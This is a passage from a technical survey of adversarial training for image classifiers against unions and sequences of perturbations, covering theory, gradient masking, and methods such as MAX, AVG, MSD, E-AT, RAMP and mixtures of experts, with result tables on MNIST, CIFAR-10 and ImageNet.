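Neither theorem shows that the same conflict must arise for photographs. The model contains only two sources of evidence about the label, and each attack can reverse one of them completely. Photographs may contain other evidence that survives both attacks. The $\ell_1$ proof would apply to photographs only if faint noise on a picture of a cat and a few changed pixels in a picture of a dog gave images that nobody could tell apart. Researchers try to choose radii at which people still recognise the image, so human vision is at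 least a rough example of a classifier that resists both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh point out that their data are much simpler than real data. They hypothesise that current networks rely on superficial statistics that share some properties with the weak features.

Even in the model, the conflict depends on the attack sizes. Suppose the strong feature is right 97.7% of the time and the $\ell_\infty$ noise has size 0.15 instead of 0.2. Tramèr and Boneh constructed a classifier with a union accuracy of at least 65% against this noise and $\ell_1$ noise of size 3. With 400 weak features, it uses the sign of

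$$3 \cdot \mathrm{sign}(x_0) + 0.1 \sum_{i=1}^{400} x_i.$$

The score includes only the sign of $x_0$, so the $\ell_1$ attacker gains nothing by changing that feature further once its sign has flipped. The attacker must use the rest of the budget on the weak features, where $\ell_1$ noise does little damage.

*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) refers to "inherent trade-offs" between types of robustness. For images, this claim is stronger than the theorems justify. Experiments are needed to determine whether a trade-off exists for images and how large it is.

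### Joint training on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They trained some networks against a single attack and others against several attacks jointly, using either the worst attack for each image (the "max" rule) or all the attacks (the "avg" rule).

If joint training did not reduce accuracy, one network would do as well against each attack as the specialist trained on that attack alone. In the best case, the attacks would also succeed on the same images, so the network's union accuracy would equal the lowest specialist accuracy. The table compares this ceiling with the union accuracy of the best joint network, which used the "max" rule in every case. The noise radii were 0.3 ($\ell_\infty$), 10 ($\ell_1$) and 2 ($\ell_2$) on MNIST, and $4/255$ ($\ell_\infty$) and $2000/255$ ($\ell_1$)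 on CIFAR-10. The spatial attack used Engstrom and colleagues' ranges of 30 degrees and 3 pixels.

| Dataset and attacks | Specialists' accuracies | Ceiling | Best joint network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ | 71.0%, 66.2% | 66.2% | 61.1% |
| CIFAR-10: $\ell_\infty$, rotation-translation | 71.0%, 82.5% | 71.0% | 65.7% |
| MNIST: $\ell_\infty$, rotation-translation | 91.4%, 94.6% | 91.4% | 83.8% |
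| MNIST: $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ | 91.1%, 78.5%, 71.8% | 71.8% | 52.4% |

Joint training clearly helped. On CIFAR-10, union accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ noise was only 16.4% for the $\ell_\infty$ specialist and 53.1% for the $\ell_1$ specialist. Yet the joint networks fell short of the ceiling in all four cases, by five to eight points in three and by 19 in the fourth. Tramèr and Boneh tested on 1,000 images, so a figure near 60% has a sampling error of about three points either way, and the exact size of the smaller gaps is uncertain.

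These results look quite different from the statistical model, where no classifier does better than chance against both attacks. On CIFAR-10, the joint network classified 65.7% of images correctly under $\ell_\infty$ noise, 62.5% under $\ell_1$ noise and 61.1% under both. So only 4.6% of the images were classified correctly under $\ell_\infty$ but not $\ell_1$ noise, and only 1.4% under $\ell_1$ but not $\ell_\infty$ noise. This overlap suggests that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the attack. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* notes that robustness to $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ noise can even bring robustness to the other $\ell_p$ norms.

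Some evidence also suggests that training, and not only the data, causes part of the shortfall. The joint CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on their training images, so they could fit both attacks at once but failed to generalise. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised the training images because they learned no features robust to both attacks.

They also describe a simple classifier that joint training failed to find. Rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image leaves black pixels at its edges. A program could send images with these pixels to the rotation specialist and all others to the $\ell_\infty$ specialist. This would match both specialists and give an average accuracy of about 76.8%, compared with 73.0% for the best joint network. Nothing in the data prevents a network from computing the same rule. More recent work also suggests that training methods can be improved.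 *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights to an existing method, and reports state-of-the-art union accuracy on CIFAR-10 against $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ noise.

### Gradient masking on MNIST

The 19-point gap on MNIST has a more specific cause. Tramèr and Boneh first noticed that the network trained only on $\ell_\infty$ noise had 78.1% accuracy against PGD with $\ell_2$ noise, oddly higher than the 74.7% of the network trained on $\ell_2$ noise. But the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predictions and no gradients, cut its accuracy to 14.0%. Against all the $\ell_2$ attacks combined, its accuracy was 11.3%, compared with 71.8% for the network trained on $\ell_2$ noise.

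The explanation lies in the network's first layer. Almost every MNIST pixel is close to 0 or 1 (ink), and $\ell_\infty$ noise of size 0.3 can only move it to between 0 and 0.3 or between 0.7 and 1. The network learned filters that switch on when a pixel passes 0.3 or 0.7, such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha(x - 0.3))$, which is zero for any $x$ up to 0.3. This noise can rarely switch the filters on or off, so they defend well against it.

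An $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attacker can activate a filter by changing one pixel by more than 0.3. But the filter's gradient is zero at a background pixel, so PGD has no information about which pixels to change. The same problem occurs with a defence that rounds its input.

The jointly trained networks learned the same filters. These reduce the loss on $\ell_\infty$ examples, as they should. They also reduce the loss on the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ examples used in training, but they do this by making the PGD-style attacks that generate those examples fail. The "max" network had 75.7% accuracy against $\ell_2$ PGD, but 59.7% against the Boundary Attack and 56.0% against all the $\ell_2$ attacks combined.

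Researchers already knew that training on a weak attack such as FGSM can cause masking. This experiment showed that training on strong gradient-based attacks can cause it too, when the network must resist several norms. The training therefore never solved the inner maximisation, so the MNIST result is poor evidence that the norms unavoidably conflict. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks or extending provable defences to several perturbation types, though both take a lot of computation.

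### Mixing two attacks within one budget

So far the attacker has had to choose one perturbation type for each image. Tramèr and Boneh also considered an *affine* attacker, who combines two types in one image, using a share $\beta$ of the permitted size for the first and $1 - \beta$ for the second. For example, the attacker could use half the permitted rotation and half the permitted noise.

For a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and checks the sign, mixing two types of $\ell_p$ noise gives an attacker no advantage over using the stronger type alone. Suppose the best $\ell_\infty$ noise lowers the score by 6 and the best $\ell_1$ noise lowers it by 4. Half of each lowers it by $3 + 2 = 5$, less than the 6 from $\ell_\infty$ noise alone. A weighted average can't exceed the larger of its two parts, so a classifier that is robust to the union of the two types is also robust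 to every mixture of them. The same holds for a network that is close to linear around each image.

It fails for other classifiers. In the model with 400 weak features, $\ell_\infty$ noise of size 0.15 and $\ell_1$ noise of size 3, the non-linear classifier had a union accuracy of at least 65%. An affine attacker can use a third of the $\ell_1$ budget, or 1, to set the strong feature to 0. That leaves two thirds of the $\ell_\infty$ budget, or 0.1, which is just enough to set the mean of every weak feature to 0. The input then contains no information about the label, so no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy.

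Even against linear classifiers, an attack that mixes noise with rotations and translations is stronger than either alone. Tramèr and Boneh proved this for the statistical model, provided that the classifier gives every feature a positive weight and the strong feature the largest one. A spatial attacker often finds the most damaging position close by, so being allowed to move further doesn't help. An affine attacker, which mixes the two perturbations, can use the rest of the budget for noise instead.

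For example, suppose an input has a score of 11, and the noise and the best move can each lower it by 10. Either attack alone leaves a score of 1, so the classifier is still right. If the best move needs only 2 of the 49 available positions, the affine attacker can make it and keep $47/49$ of the noise budget, which lowers the score by about another 9.6. The final score is about $-8.6$, and the classifier is wrong.

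The experiments followed the same pattern. To attack their "max" networks with mixtures, the researchers drew random rotations and translations from the reduced range, added the reduced noise to each transformed image and kept the worst result. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 83.8% against the union of $\ell_\infty$ noise and rotation-translation to 62.6% against mixtures of them. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ noise on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%, roughly as expected for networks that are nearly linear close to each image.

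### Attacks in sequence at full strength

A real attacker who adds noise to an image has no obvious reason to rotate it less. In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) therefore let the attacker apply any permitted rotation and translation and then add $\ell_\infty$ noise of the full radius. They argue that the noise remains imperceptible on the rotated image. If each attack may also leave the image unchanged, this attacker can use every perturbation in the union, along with many others.

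On CIFAR-10, with a noise radius of 0.031 (about $8/255$), their network trained on the union had 49.9% accuracy against the union but only 14.3% against the sequence. A network trained on $\ell_\infty$ examples, spatial examples and sequences, chosen at random for each image, had 49.2% accuracy against the union and 35.3% against the sequence.

Surprisingly, a network trained only on sequences had only 19.4% accuracy against them. One possible reason is that training picked the most damaging of ten random rotations and translations and then ran PGD on that image, but the transformation that is most damaging on its own isn't necessarily the best starting point for noise. The advantage of varied training was less consistent on MNIST, where training only on sequences worked better at two of the three settings that Rowe and colleagues tried.

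Dai and colleagues express robustness to sequences as a loss that fits into the multiple-attack game. If there are $k$ attacks $P_1, \dots, P_k$, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{comp}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max_{i_1, \dots, i_k} \; \ell\big(h(P_{i_1}(\cdots P_{i_k}(x))), y\big).$$

Here each $P_i$ finds the most damaging change of its own type to the image it receives. The formula lets the attacker use the same attack more than once, so two rounds of noise together could exceed the radius allowed for one. It also has the same weakness as Rowe and colleagues' training examples, because choosing the most damaging change at each step does not always produce the most damaging sequence.

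Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, trained against longer sequences that use each attack once. Their attacker can change an image's hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, rotate it by up to 10 degrees, and add $\ell_\infty$ noise. Some of these changes can be obvious, since the hue can shift anywhere on the colour wheel. The attacker uses gradients at each step to find that change's most damaging strength.

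The order of the perturbations also matters. On ImageNet, a large dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, shifting the contrast and then adding noise fooled a network trained against $\ell_\infty$ noise on 58.2% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 48.8% when the noise was added first. Presumably changing the contrast afterwards disrupts noise that PGD had tuned to the earlier image.

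Six attacks can occur in 720 orders, which is too many to try for every batch. Hsiung and colleagues instead use a table of weights with a row for each position in the sequence and a column for each attack. They blend the attacks at each position according to these weights, adjust the weights to raise the loss, and then convert the weights into a single order. The table below gives the CIFAR-10 accuracies of ResNet-50 networks when the attacker chooses the order this way and the noise radius is $8/255$.

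| Training | Clean | Five colour and rotation changes | The same five and $\ell_\infty$ noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 44.2% | 0.0% |
| $\ell_\infty$ noise only | 87.0% | 21.3% | 3.7% |
| Sequences in random order | 82.3% | 66.0% | 18.8% |
| Sequences in a chosen order | 82.1% | 66.6% | 21.8% |

Training on $\ell_\infty$ noise halved the network's accuracy against the colour and rotation changes. This is direct evidence from real images that defending against one perturbation type can weaken a network against others. Training on sequences reversed the damage, but clean accuracy was about five points lower than with $\ell_\infty$ training. Hsiung and colleagues began from a network already trained on $\ell_\infty$ noise, because training on sequences from scratch was unstable.

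Noise remained the hardest part of the sequence to resist. On ImageNet, their network had 60.0% clean accuracy, 51.0% when the attacker could change only the hue, and 38.9% against all five colour and rotation changes. Adding $\ell_\infty$ noise with a radius of $4/255$ reduced accuracy to 11.8%.

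## How are classifiers trained against a known union of attacks?

Tramèr and Boneh used networks trained against each attack alone to estimate the accuracy possible against several attacks at once. The networks they trained against all the attacks together fell 5 to 19 percentage points short of that estimate. At least part of the gap came from the training method, so later researchers looked for better methods. These methods all start from the original min-max objective and let the attacker choose from the union of the attacks' perturbation sets.

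The inner maximum is the hard part of training against a union of $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ balls. PGD needs one norm to choose its step and one region to project onto, but the union involves three norms and three regions.

### The MAX and AVG rules

The simplest method is to run a separate PGD attack for each attack type and then combine the results. Tramèr and Boneh's "max" rule (MAX in later papers) trains on whichever altered image has the highest loss. Their "avg" rule (AVG) trains on all the altered images and adds up their losses.

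Suppose the three attacks on an image reach losses of 2.0, 1.9 and 0.3. MAX trains only on the first, although the second is almost as damaging. AVG trains on all three, including the third, which does little harm. If every PGD attack found the true maximum for its type, MAX would solve the inner problem exactly. AVG has a different objective, the total loss, which can fall while the loss under one attack rises.

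Both rules multiply the computation needed to generate training images by the number of attack types. AVG also updates the network on several altered copies of each image.

Each rule can also go wrong in training. Under MAX, the network learns from an attack type only when that type's PGD attack finds the highest loss. If gradient masking weakens the $\ell_1$ attack, for example, the network stops training on $\ell_1$ noise even though it is still vulnerable to it. When Maini and colleagues retrained networks with both rules, they had to adjust the training by hand. On MNIST, they stopped MAX after four epochs (passes through the training data) because further training favoured $\ell_\infty$ robustness and reduced robustness to the other attacks. They also trained with an $\ell_1$ radius of 12 under both rules but tested at 10. On CIFAR-10, they trained with an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.3 under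 both rules and tested at 0.5.

Even after these adjustments, neither rule was reliably better. Union accuracy on MNIST was 42.1% for MAX and 34.9% for AVG, but on CIFAR-10 it was 34.9% for MAX and 40.6% for AVG. The AVG network on MNIST also showed gradient masking. Its accuracy was 66.5% against PGD with $\ell_1$ noise, but only 45.4% against the Pointwise Attack, which uses no gradients.

### Multi steepest descent

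Maini and colleagues' own method, multi steepest descent (MSD), builds one perturbation and reconsiders the choice of norm at every step. For each training image, it works as follows:

1. Start with no perturbation, $\delta = 0$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at $x + \delta$.
3. For each norm $p$, take the steepest step $v_p$ from the current $\delta$ and project the result onto that norm's ball. This gives one candidate per norm, $\delta_p = \mathcal{P}_p(\delta + v_p)$.
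4. Compute the loss at each candidate and keep the candidate with the highest loss as the new $\delta$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then train the network on $x + \delta$.

Every candidate lies in at least one of the balls, so the final perturbation belongs to the union. MSD therefore doesn't train against perturbations that mix noise types and fall outside every ball.

A small example shows how the chosen norm can change. The input has two pixels and the loss is linear with gradient $(4, -3)$, so a perturbation $(\delta_1, \delta_2)$ raises the loss by $4\delta_1 - 3\delta_2$. For $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ respectively, the step sizes are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the radii are 0.2, 0.35 and 0.4.

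In the first step, no candidate reaches the edge of its ball, so the projections change nothing. The $\ell_\infty$ step changes each pixel by 0.1. The $\ell_2$ step follows the gradient, which has length 5, and gives $0.2 \times (0.8, -0.6) = (0.16, -0.12)$. The $\ell_1$ step changes only the first pixel, by 0.3, and raises the loss by $4 \times 0.3 = 1.2$, the largest increase of the three.

The second step starts from $(0.3, 0)$, and now all three candidates leave their balls:

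- The $\ell_\infty$ step leads to $(0.4, -0.1)$, which clipping reduces to $(0.2, -0.1)$.
- The $\ell_2$ step leads to $(0.46, -0.12)$, which has length 0.475. Shrinking it to length 0.35 gives about $(0.339, -0.088)$.
- The $\ell_1$ step leads to $(0.6, 0)$, which the projection reduces to $(0.4, 0)$.

| Step | $\ell_\infty$ candidate | $\ell_2$ candidate | $\ell_1$ candidate | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
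| 1 | $(0.1, -0.1)$, gain 0.7 | $(0.16, -0.12)$, gain 1.0 | $(0.3, 0)$, gain 1.2 | $\ell_1$ |
| 2 | $(0.2, -0.1)$, gain 1.1 | $(0.339, -0.088)$, gain 1.62 | $(0.4, 0)$, gain 1.60 | $\ell_2$ |

MSD has no advantage on this loss. Two steps of ordinary $\ell_2$ PGD reach $(0.28, -0.21)$, for a gain of 1.75, the highest possible in the union. MAX would find this point immediately, while MSD has reached only 1.62 and needs more steps to get close. Any benefit from MSD must come from the curved losses of real networks. On those losses, a separate $\ell_\infty$ attack can never pass through a point such as $(0.3, 0)$, which lies outside its ball, even if a better perturbation lies beyond that point. Maini and colleagues call such attacks "myopic" because each searches only its own ball.

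In MSD, all the candidates in a step use the same gradient, so each extra norm adds only an evaluation of the loss. On CIFAR-10, MSD took 50 steps per image, whereas MAX and AVG took 140 (40 for $\ell_\infty$, 50 for $\ell_2$ and 50 for $\ell_1$), with a separate gradient for each step.

The pure $\ell_1$ step is slow on real images because it changes one pixel value at a time. Maini and colleagues instead spread the step over the 5 to 20 most sensitive values, choosing the number at random, and found that the randomness reduced gradient masking.

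### What multi steepest descent achieved

In 2020, MSD set a record for union accuracy on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 trained with it had 47.0% union accuracy against $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ noise with radii of 0.03, 0.5 and 12, compared with 40.6% for AVG, the better of the earlier rules. A model trained only on $\ell_\infty$ noise had 50.7% accuracy against that noise, only about four points above MSD's union accuracy, but its own union accuracy was 15.6%.

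MSD was also easier to tune. In a search over step sizes on MNIST, about 40% of the MSD networks exceeded 50% union accuracy, while only 10% of the MAX networks exceeded 40%. The MSD networks also had fewer of the thresholding filters that caused gradient masking in Tramèr and Boneh's experiments.

On MNIST, Maini and colleagues give MAX a union accuracy of 42.1%, but Tramèr and Boneh had reported 52.4% for the same rule and the same radii of 0.3, 2 and 10. One reason is that Maini and colleagues used a harder test, with more attacks and, for most of them, restarts from 10 random points. They found that the restarts lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points across all models. When they tested their MSD network in a way that resembled the earlier evaluation, the same network's union accuracy rose from 58.4% to 65.2%. The two MAX networks also came from different training runs, which may account for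 some of the difference.

MSD beat MAX in both kinds of test, by about 16 points in the harder one and 13 in the easier one. Its lead was much smaller on CIFAR-10 when Maini and colleagues used Tramèr and Boneh's setting, which has a wider network and only two types of noise ($\ell_\infty$ of radius $4/255$ and $\ell_1$ of radius $2000/255$). Union accuracy was 63.2% for MSD, 61.1% for MAX and 59.4% for AVG. The two-point difference between MSD and MAX could be chance, since the test used only 1,000 images. The choice of rule seems to matter most when there are more types of noise to balance or when masking is a risk.

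### Learning a weight for each attack type

MAX gives one attack all the influence, and AVG gives every attack the same influence. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) allows weightings in between. It gives each of the $K$ attack types a nonnegative weight $w_i$, and the weights must add up to 1. The set of all such weightings is called the probability simplex, which for three attacks is a triangle with one attack at each corner.

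The attacker chooses the weights as well as the perturbations:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \max_{w,\, \delta_1, \dots, \delta_K} \; \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\, L(\theta, x + \delta_i, y) \;-\; \frac{\gamma}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left( w_i - \frac{1}{K} \right)^2$$

Without the last term, the sum is linear in the weights, so the attacker maximises the sum by putting all the weight on the attack with the highest loss, which is the MAX rule. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes training unstable, because a small change in the losses can switch all the weight to a different attack. The last term penalises unequal weights. As $\gamma$ grows, the weights approach $1/K$ and the rule approaches AVG.

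Suppose three attacks reach losses of 1.5, 1.2 and 0.9. When no weight reaches zero, the best choice for the attacker is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{L_i - \bar{L}}{\gamma},$$

where $\bar{L}$ is the mean loss, here 1.2. With $\gamma = 10$, the weights are 0.36, 0.33 and 0.30, which is almost AVG. With $\gamma = 1$, they are 0.63, 0.33 and 0.03. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the formula would make the third weight negative, and the attacker instead chooses 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Once $\gamma$ is 0.3 or less, all the weight goes to the first attack.

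The algorithm adjusts the weights with small gradient steps while PGD adjusts the perturbations, and projects the weights back onto the simplex, rather than solving for them exactly. Wang and colleagues report that training takes 1.15 times as long as with MAX or AVG. The weights also change with the difficulty of each attack. When the researchers kept the $\ell_\infty$ radius at 0.2 on MNIST and raised the $\ell_2$ radius from 1 to 4, the weight on $\ell_2$ noise increased.

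They used the same architecture and radii as Maini and colleagues, so the four rules can go in one table. All the networks are ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, with radii of 0.03 for $\ell_\infty$, 0.5 for $\ell_2$ and 12 for $\ell_1$. The last column shows the results of repeating the union test with AutoAttack.

| Rule | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ | Union | Union, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
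| MAX | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% | 30.8% |
| AVG | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% | 40.4% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% | 44.1% |
| Learned weights | 81.5% | 49.2% | 68.0% | 50.0% | 48.7% | 46.2% |

Learned weights beat MSD by about two points of union accuracy, because they improve accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ noise. Under AutoAttack, the network with learned weights was 46.9% accurate against $\ell_\infty$ noise, compared with 44.4% for MSD, and slightly less accurate than MSD against $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ noise. For both networks, union accuracy is less than a point below $\ell_\infty$ accuracy, so nearly every image classified correctly under $\ell_\infty$ noise was also classified correctly under the other two. At these radii, a training method can therefore raise union accuracy only by improving accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ noise without losing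 too much against the others.

### One attack per batch

Running every attack on every image becomes impractical when the list is long. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* considers 21 attacks, for which MAX would need 21 searches per image.

A defender can save computation by picking one attack at random for each batch of images. If all the attacks are equally likely, the average update points in the same direction as the AVG update, but training is noisier. Madaan and colleagues combined random selection with a generator, a second model that learns to produce noise for additional training images.

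Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, trained a large convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, sampling either $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_1$ noise for each batch. This took 51 hours and 59 minutes, almost the same as training on $\ell_\infty$ noise alone (51 hours and 47 minutes) or $\ell_1$ noise alone (52 hours and 18 minutes).

Equal sampling may be a poor choice for a long and varied list, though. The bandit study took a CIFAR-10 network that already resisted $\ell_\infty$ noise and fine-tuned it on one attack at a time for three epochs. Fine-tuning on $\ell_p$ noise improved robustness to most "semantic" attacks, which change visible properties of an image such as its colours. But fine-tuning on most semantic attacks tended to reduce robustness to $\ell_p$ noise. If most of the 21 attacks were semantic, sampling them equally could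 therefore reduce the $\ell_p$ robustness that helps against many of the others.

### Training on two norms to resist three

Croce and Hein reduced the list itself. Their 2022 method, extreme-norm adversarial training or E-AT, starts from a network that already resists one type of noise and briefly fine-tunes it on $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ noise. It leaves out $\ell_2$, which lies between the two extremes. (Fine-tuning of this kind can also add an attack that someone discovers after deployment.)

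A short calculation shows why this can work. For a linear loss with gradient $g$, the most damaging $\ell_1$ noise of radius $\varepsilon_1$ raises the loss by $\varepsilon_1 \|g\|_\infty$, and the most damaging $\ell_\infty$ noise of radius $\varepsilon_\infty$ raises it by $\varepsilon_\infty \|g\|_1$. Since $\|g\|_2^2$ is never more than $\|g\|_\infty \|g\|_1$, $\ell_2$ noise of radius $\sqrt{\varepsilon_1 \varepsilon_\infty}$ raises the loss by at most

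$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_1 \varepsilon_\infty}\; \|g\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\varepsilon_1 \|g\|_\infty \cdot \varepsilon_\infty \|g\|_1}.$$

The right-hand side is the geometric mean of the damage from the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. With $\varepsilon_1 = 12$ and $\varepsilon_\infty = 8/255$, the formula gives an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.61. A linear classifier that resists both attacks at these sizes therefore also resists $\ell_2$ noise at the usual radius of 0.5.

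Real networks are not linear, but the results of Yan and colleagues agree with the calculation. They trained one ResNet-18 on $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ noise with these radii. Its accuracy against $\ell_2$ noise of radius 0.5, which was absent from its training, was 64.9%, compared with 65.5% for a network trained only on that noise. Its union accuracy was 40.4%, about five points below the 45.8% that a network trained only on $\ell_\infty$ noise reached against that noise alone.

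The shortcut should fail if the $\ell_2$ radius is much larger than 0.61. *S2O* includes such a test. It compares several methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, first at radii where $\ell_1$ noise is the hardest to resist, and then with more $\ell_\infty$ noise and an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.5. One of these methods, RAMP (Jiang and Singh, 2024), adds a penalty when the network's logits for an image differ between attacks in different norms. This discourages the network from resisting one type of noise at the expense of another.

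| Radii ($\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$, $\ell_1$) | Method | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2/255$, 0.5, 12 | E-AT | 87.2% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 55.4% | 55.4% |
| | MAX | 85.6% | 72.1% | 63.6% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| | RAMP | 86.3% | 73.3% | 64.9% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| | RAMP with S2O | 87.1% | 73.6% | 65.3% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| $8/255$, 1.5, 12 | E-AT | 83.5% | 41.0% | 25.5% | 52.9% | 25.5% |
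| | MAX | 74.6% | 42.9% | 35.7% | 50.3% | 35.6% |
| | RAMP | 74.4% | 43.4% | 37.2% | 51.1% | 37.1% |
| | RAMP with S2O | 74.9% | 43.4% | 37.6% | 52.6% | 37.5% |

At the larger radii, E-AT fell about ten points behind MAX, entirely because of $\ell_2$ noise. But it kept much higher clean accuracy, presumably because it had not trained on the large $\ell_2$ perturbations. At the smaller radii, the calculation guarantees only an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.31 for linear classifiers. However, $\ell_1$ noise was harder than $\ell_2$ noise in that test, so the lack of $\ell_2$ training hardly mattered.

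In every row, the union accuracy is within 0.1 points of the lowest accuracy against any single attack. Which attack gives that lowest accuracy depends on the radii. It is $\ell_1$ noise in the first half of the table, $\ell_2$ noise in the second half and $\ell_\infty$ noise in the earlier comparison of MSD with learned weights. A ranking of methods by union accuracy may therefore reflect how well each method handles a single attack, and may change if the radii change.

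### Penalising correlated weights

S2O, which is added in the last row of each half of the table, addresses the poor generalisation that Tramèr and Boneh saw in their joint networks. It treats a network's weights as random variables and gives an upper bound on the network's robust error on new images. The bound depends partly on how strongly the weights are correlated, so S2O adds a penalty for correlation. Measuring every correlation would take too much computation, so S2O estimates them from the activations that feed into the last layer, on both clean and altered images.

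The effect is clearest in an experiment with $\ell_\infty$ noise alone. Ordinary adversarial training of a ResNet-18 gave 62.3% accuracy against PGD on the training images and 52.8% on the test images. With a mild penalty, the figures were 61.5% and 55.1%, so the gap shrank from 9.6 points to 6.4. AutoAttack accuracy on the test images rose by less, from 47.1% to 48.3%. Each epoch took about 20% longer with the penalty.

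Against the union, S2O improved RAMP by 0.8 points at the first set of radii and 0.4 at the second. Even with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, an accuracy near 60% has a sampling error of about one point either way, so one result per method isn't enough to confirm gains this small. The theorem behind the penalty also covers only $\ell_2$ noise, so evidence that the penalty helps against a union has to come from experiments.

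### Merging specialists

All the methods so far train one set of weights on several attacks. An alternative is to train a separate network on each attack and then combine them. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains one copy of the network on $\ell_\infty$ noise and another on $\ell_2$ noise, while a third copy keeps a running average of their weights. Late in training, the method periodically copies this average back to the first two copies, which keeps their weights close enough for averaging to work. The defender deploys only the averaged network, which is no larger than either of the other two.

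*Generalist++* reports the best "union" accuracy of the methods it compares, but this figure is the mean of the two AutoAttack accuracies. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and radii of $8/255$ for $\ell_\infty$ and $128/255$ for $\ell_2$, the averaged network had 46.2% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 65.1% under $\ell_2$ attacks, a mean of 55.7%. RAMP had 48.3% and 55.6%, a mean of 52.0%. True union accuracy can't exceed the lower figure in each pair. RAMP would have the higher union accuracy if most images that survive $\ell_\infty$ attacks also survive $\ell_2$ attacks, as in the earlier tables.

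The evidence for *Generalist++* is better on a wider network, where it kept 53.3% and 68.1%, ahead of MSD (46.7% and 67.1%) and RAMP (50.0% and 58.9%) on each type of noise. E-AT did poorly in these experiments, with 35.0% against $\ell_\infty$ noise on the ResNet-18, but the comparison was hardly fair. The researchers trained every method from scratch, although E-AT is a method for fine-tuning, and they didn't test the $\ell_1$ robustness that it is designed to provide.

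### Sending each image to an expert

Averaging may lose some of what each specialist has learned. A mixture of experts keeps the specialists separate and adds a router, a small network that sends each input to an expert. *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) applies this design to attacks under several norms.

They first train a network with weights $\theta_1$ on $\ell_1$ noise and another with weights $\theta_2$ on $\ell_\infty$ noise. They then connect the two by a curve through the space of possible weights:

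$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2\, \theta_1 + 2t(1-t)\, \omega + t^2\, \theta_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

Each value of $t$ gives a complete network. Training adjusts only $\omega$, which bends the curve, and uses MSD to make the networks along the curve robust to attacks in all three norms. Robustness to $\ell_1$ noise is highest near the $\theta_1$ end, robustness to $\ell_\infty$ noise is highest near the other end, and robustness to $\ell_2$ noise peaks between the ends.

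From this curve, Zhang and Wang choose four experts, one for clean images and one each for $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ noise. The experts have separate weights only in the three layers that matter most for robustness and share the rest. A final round of training adjusts the experts and the routers.

On CIFAR-100, the method had 18.2% union accuracy, compared with 15.2% for MSD, at radii of $8/255$ for $\ell_\infty$, 0.5 for $\ell_2$ and 12 for $\ell_1$. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it had 39.7%, compared with 35.8% for MSD, at radii of $4/255$, 2 and 75 for the same norms. The mixture has more weights than the MSD networks, so some of the gain may come from its size.

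The router also gives attackers a new target. An attacker limited to $\ell_\infty$ noise can try to send the image to the $\ell_1$ expert, which is weaker against that noise, and fool that expert at the same time. Zhang and Wang tried this attack, and accuracy fell to 14.6% on CIFAR-100 and 38.2% on ImageNet-100, both below the union accuracies they report. If the attack stayed within the same $\ell_\infty$ radius, it belongs in the union, and counting it would erase the advantage over MSD on CIFAR-100 and leave a lead of about two points on ImageNet-100.

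The same experiment also shows that ordinary tests can mislead a defender. Zhang and Wang accept an expert only if its accuracy against its worst norm is within two points of the best network on the curve. Relaxing this limit to ten points allowed more specialised experts and raised AutoAttack accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ noise on ImageNet-100 from 42.0% to 47.5%. But it lowered accuracy under the attack on the router from 38.2% to 15.7%.

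### The optimiser and when to stop

The inner maximisation has received most of the attention, but the method that updates the weights also affects union accuracy. Yan and colleagues compared four such optimisers:

- Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual choice for adversarial training, moves the weights against a running average of recent gradients.
- AdamW also rescales the step for each weight according to the size of its recent gradients.
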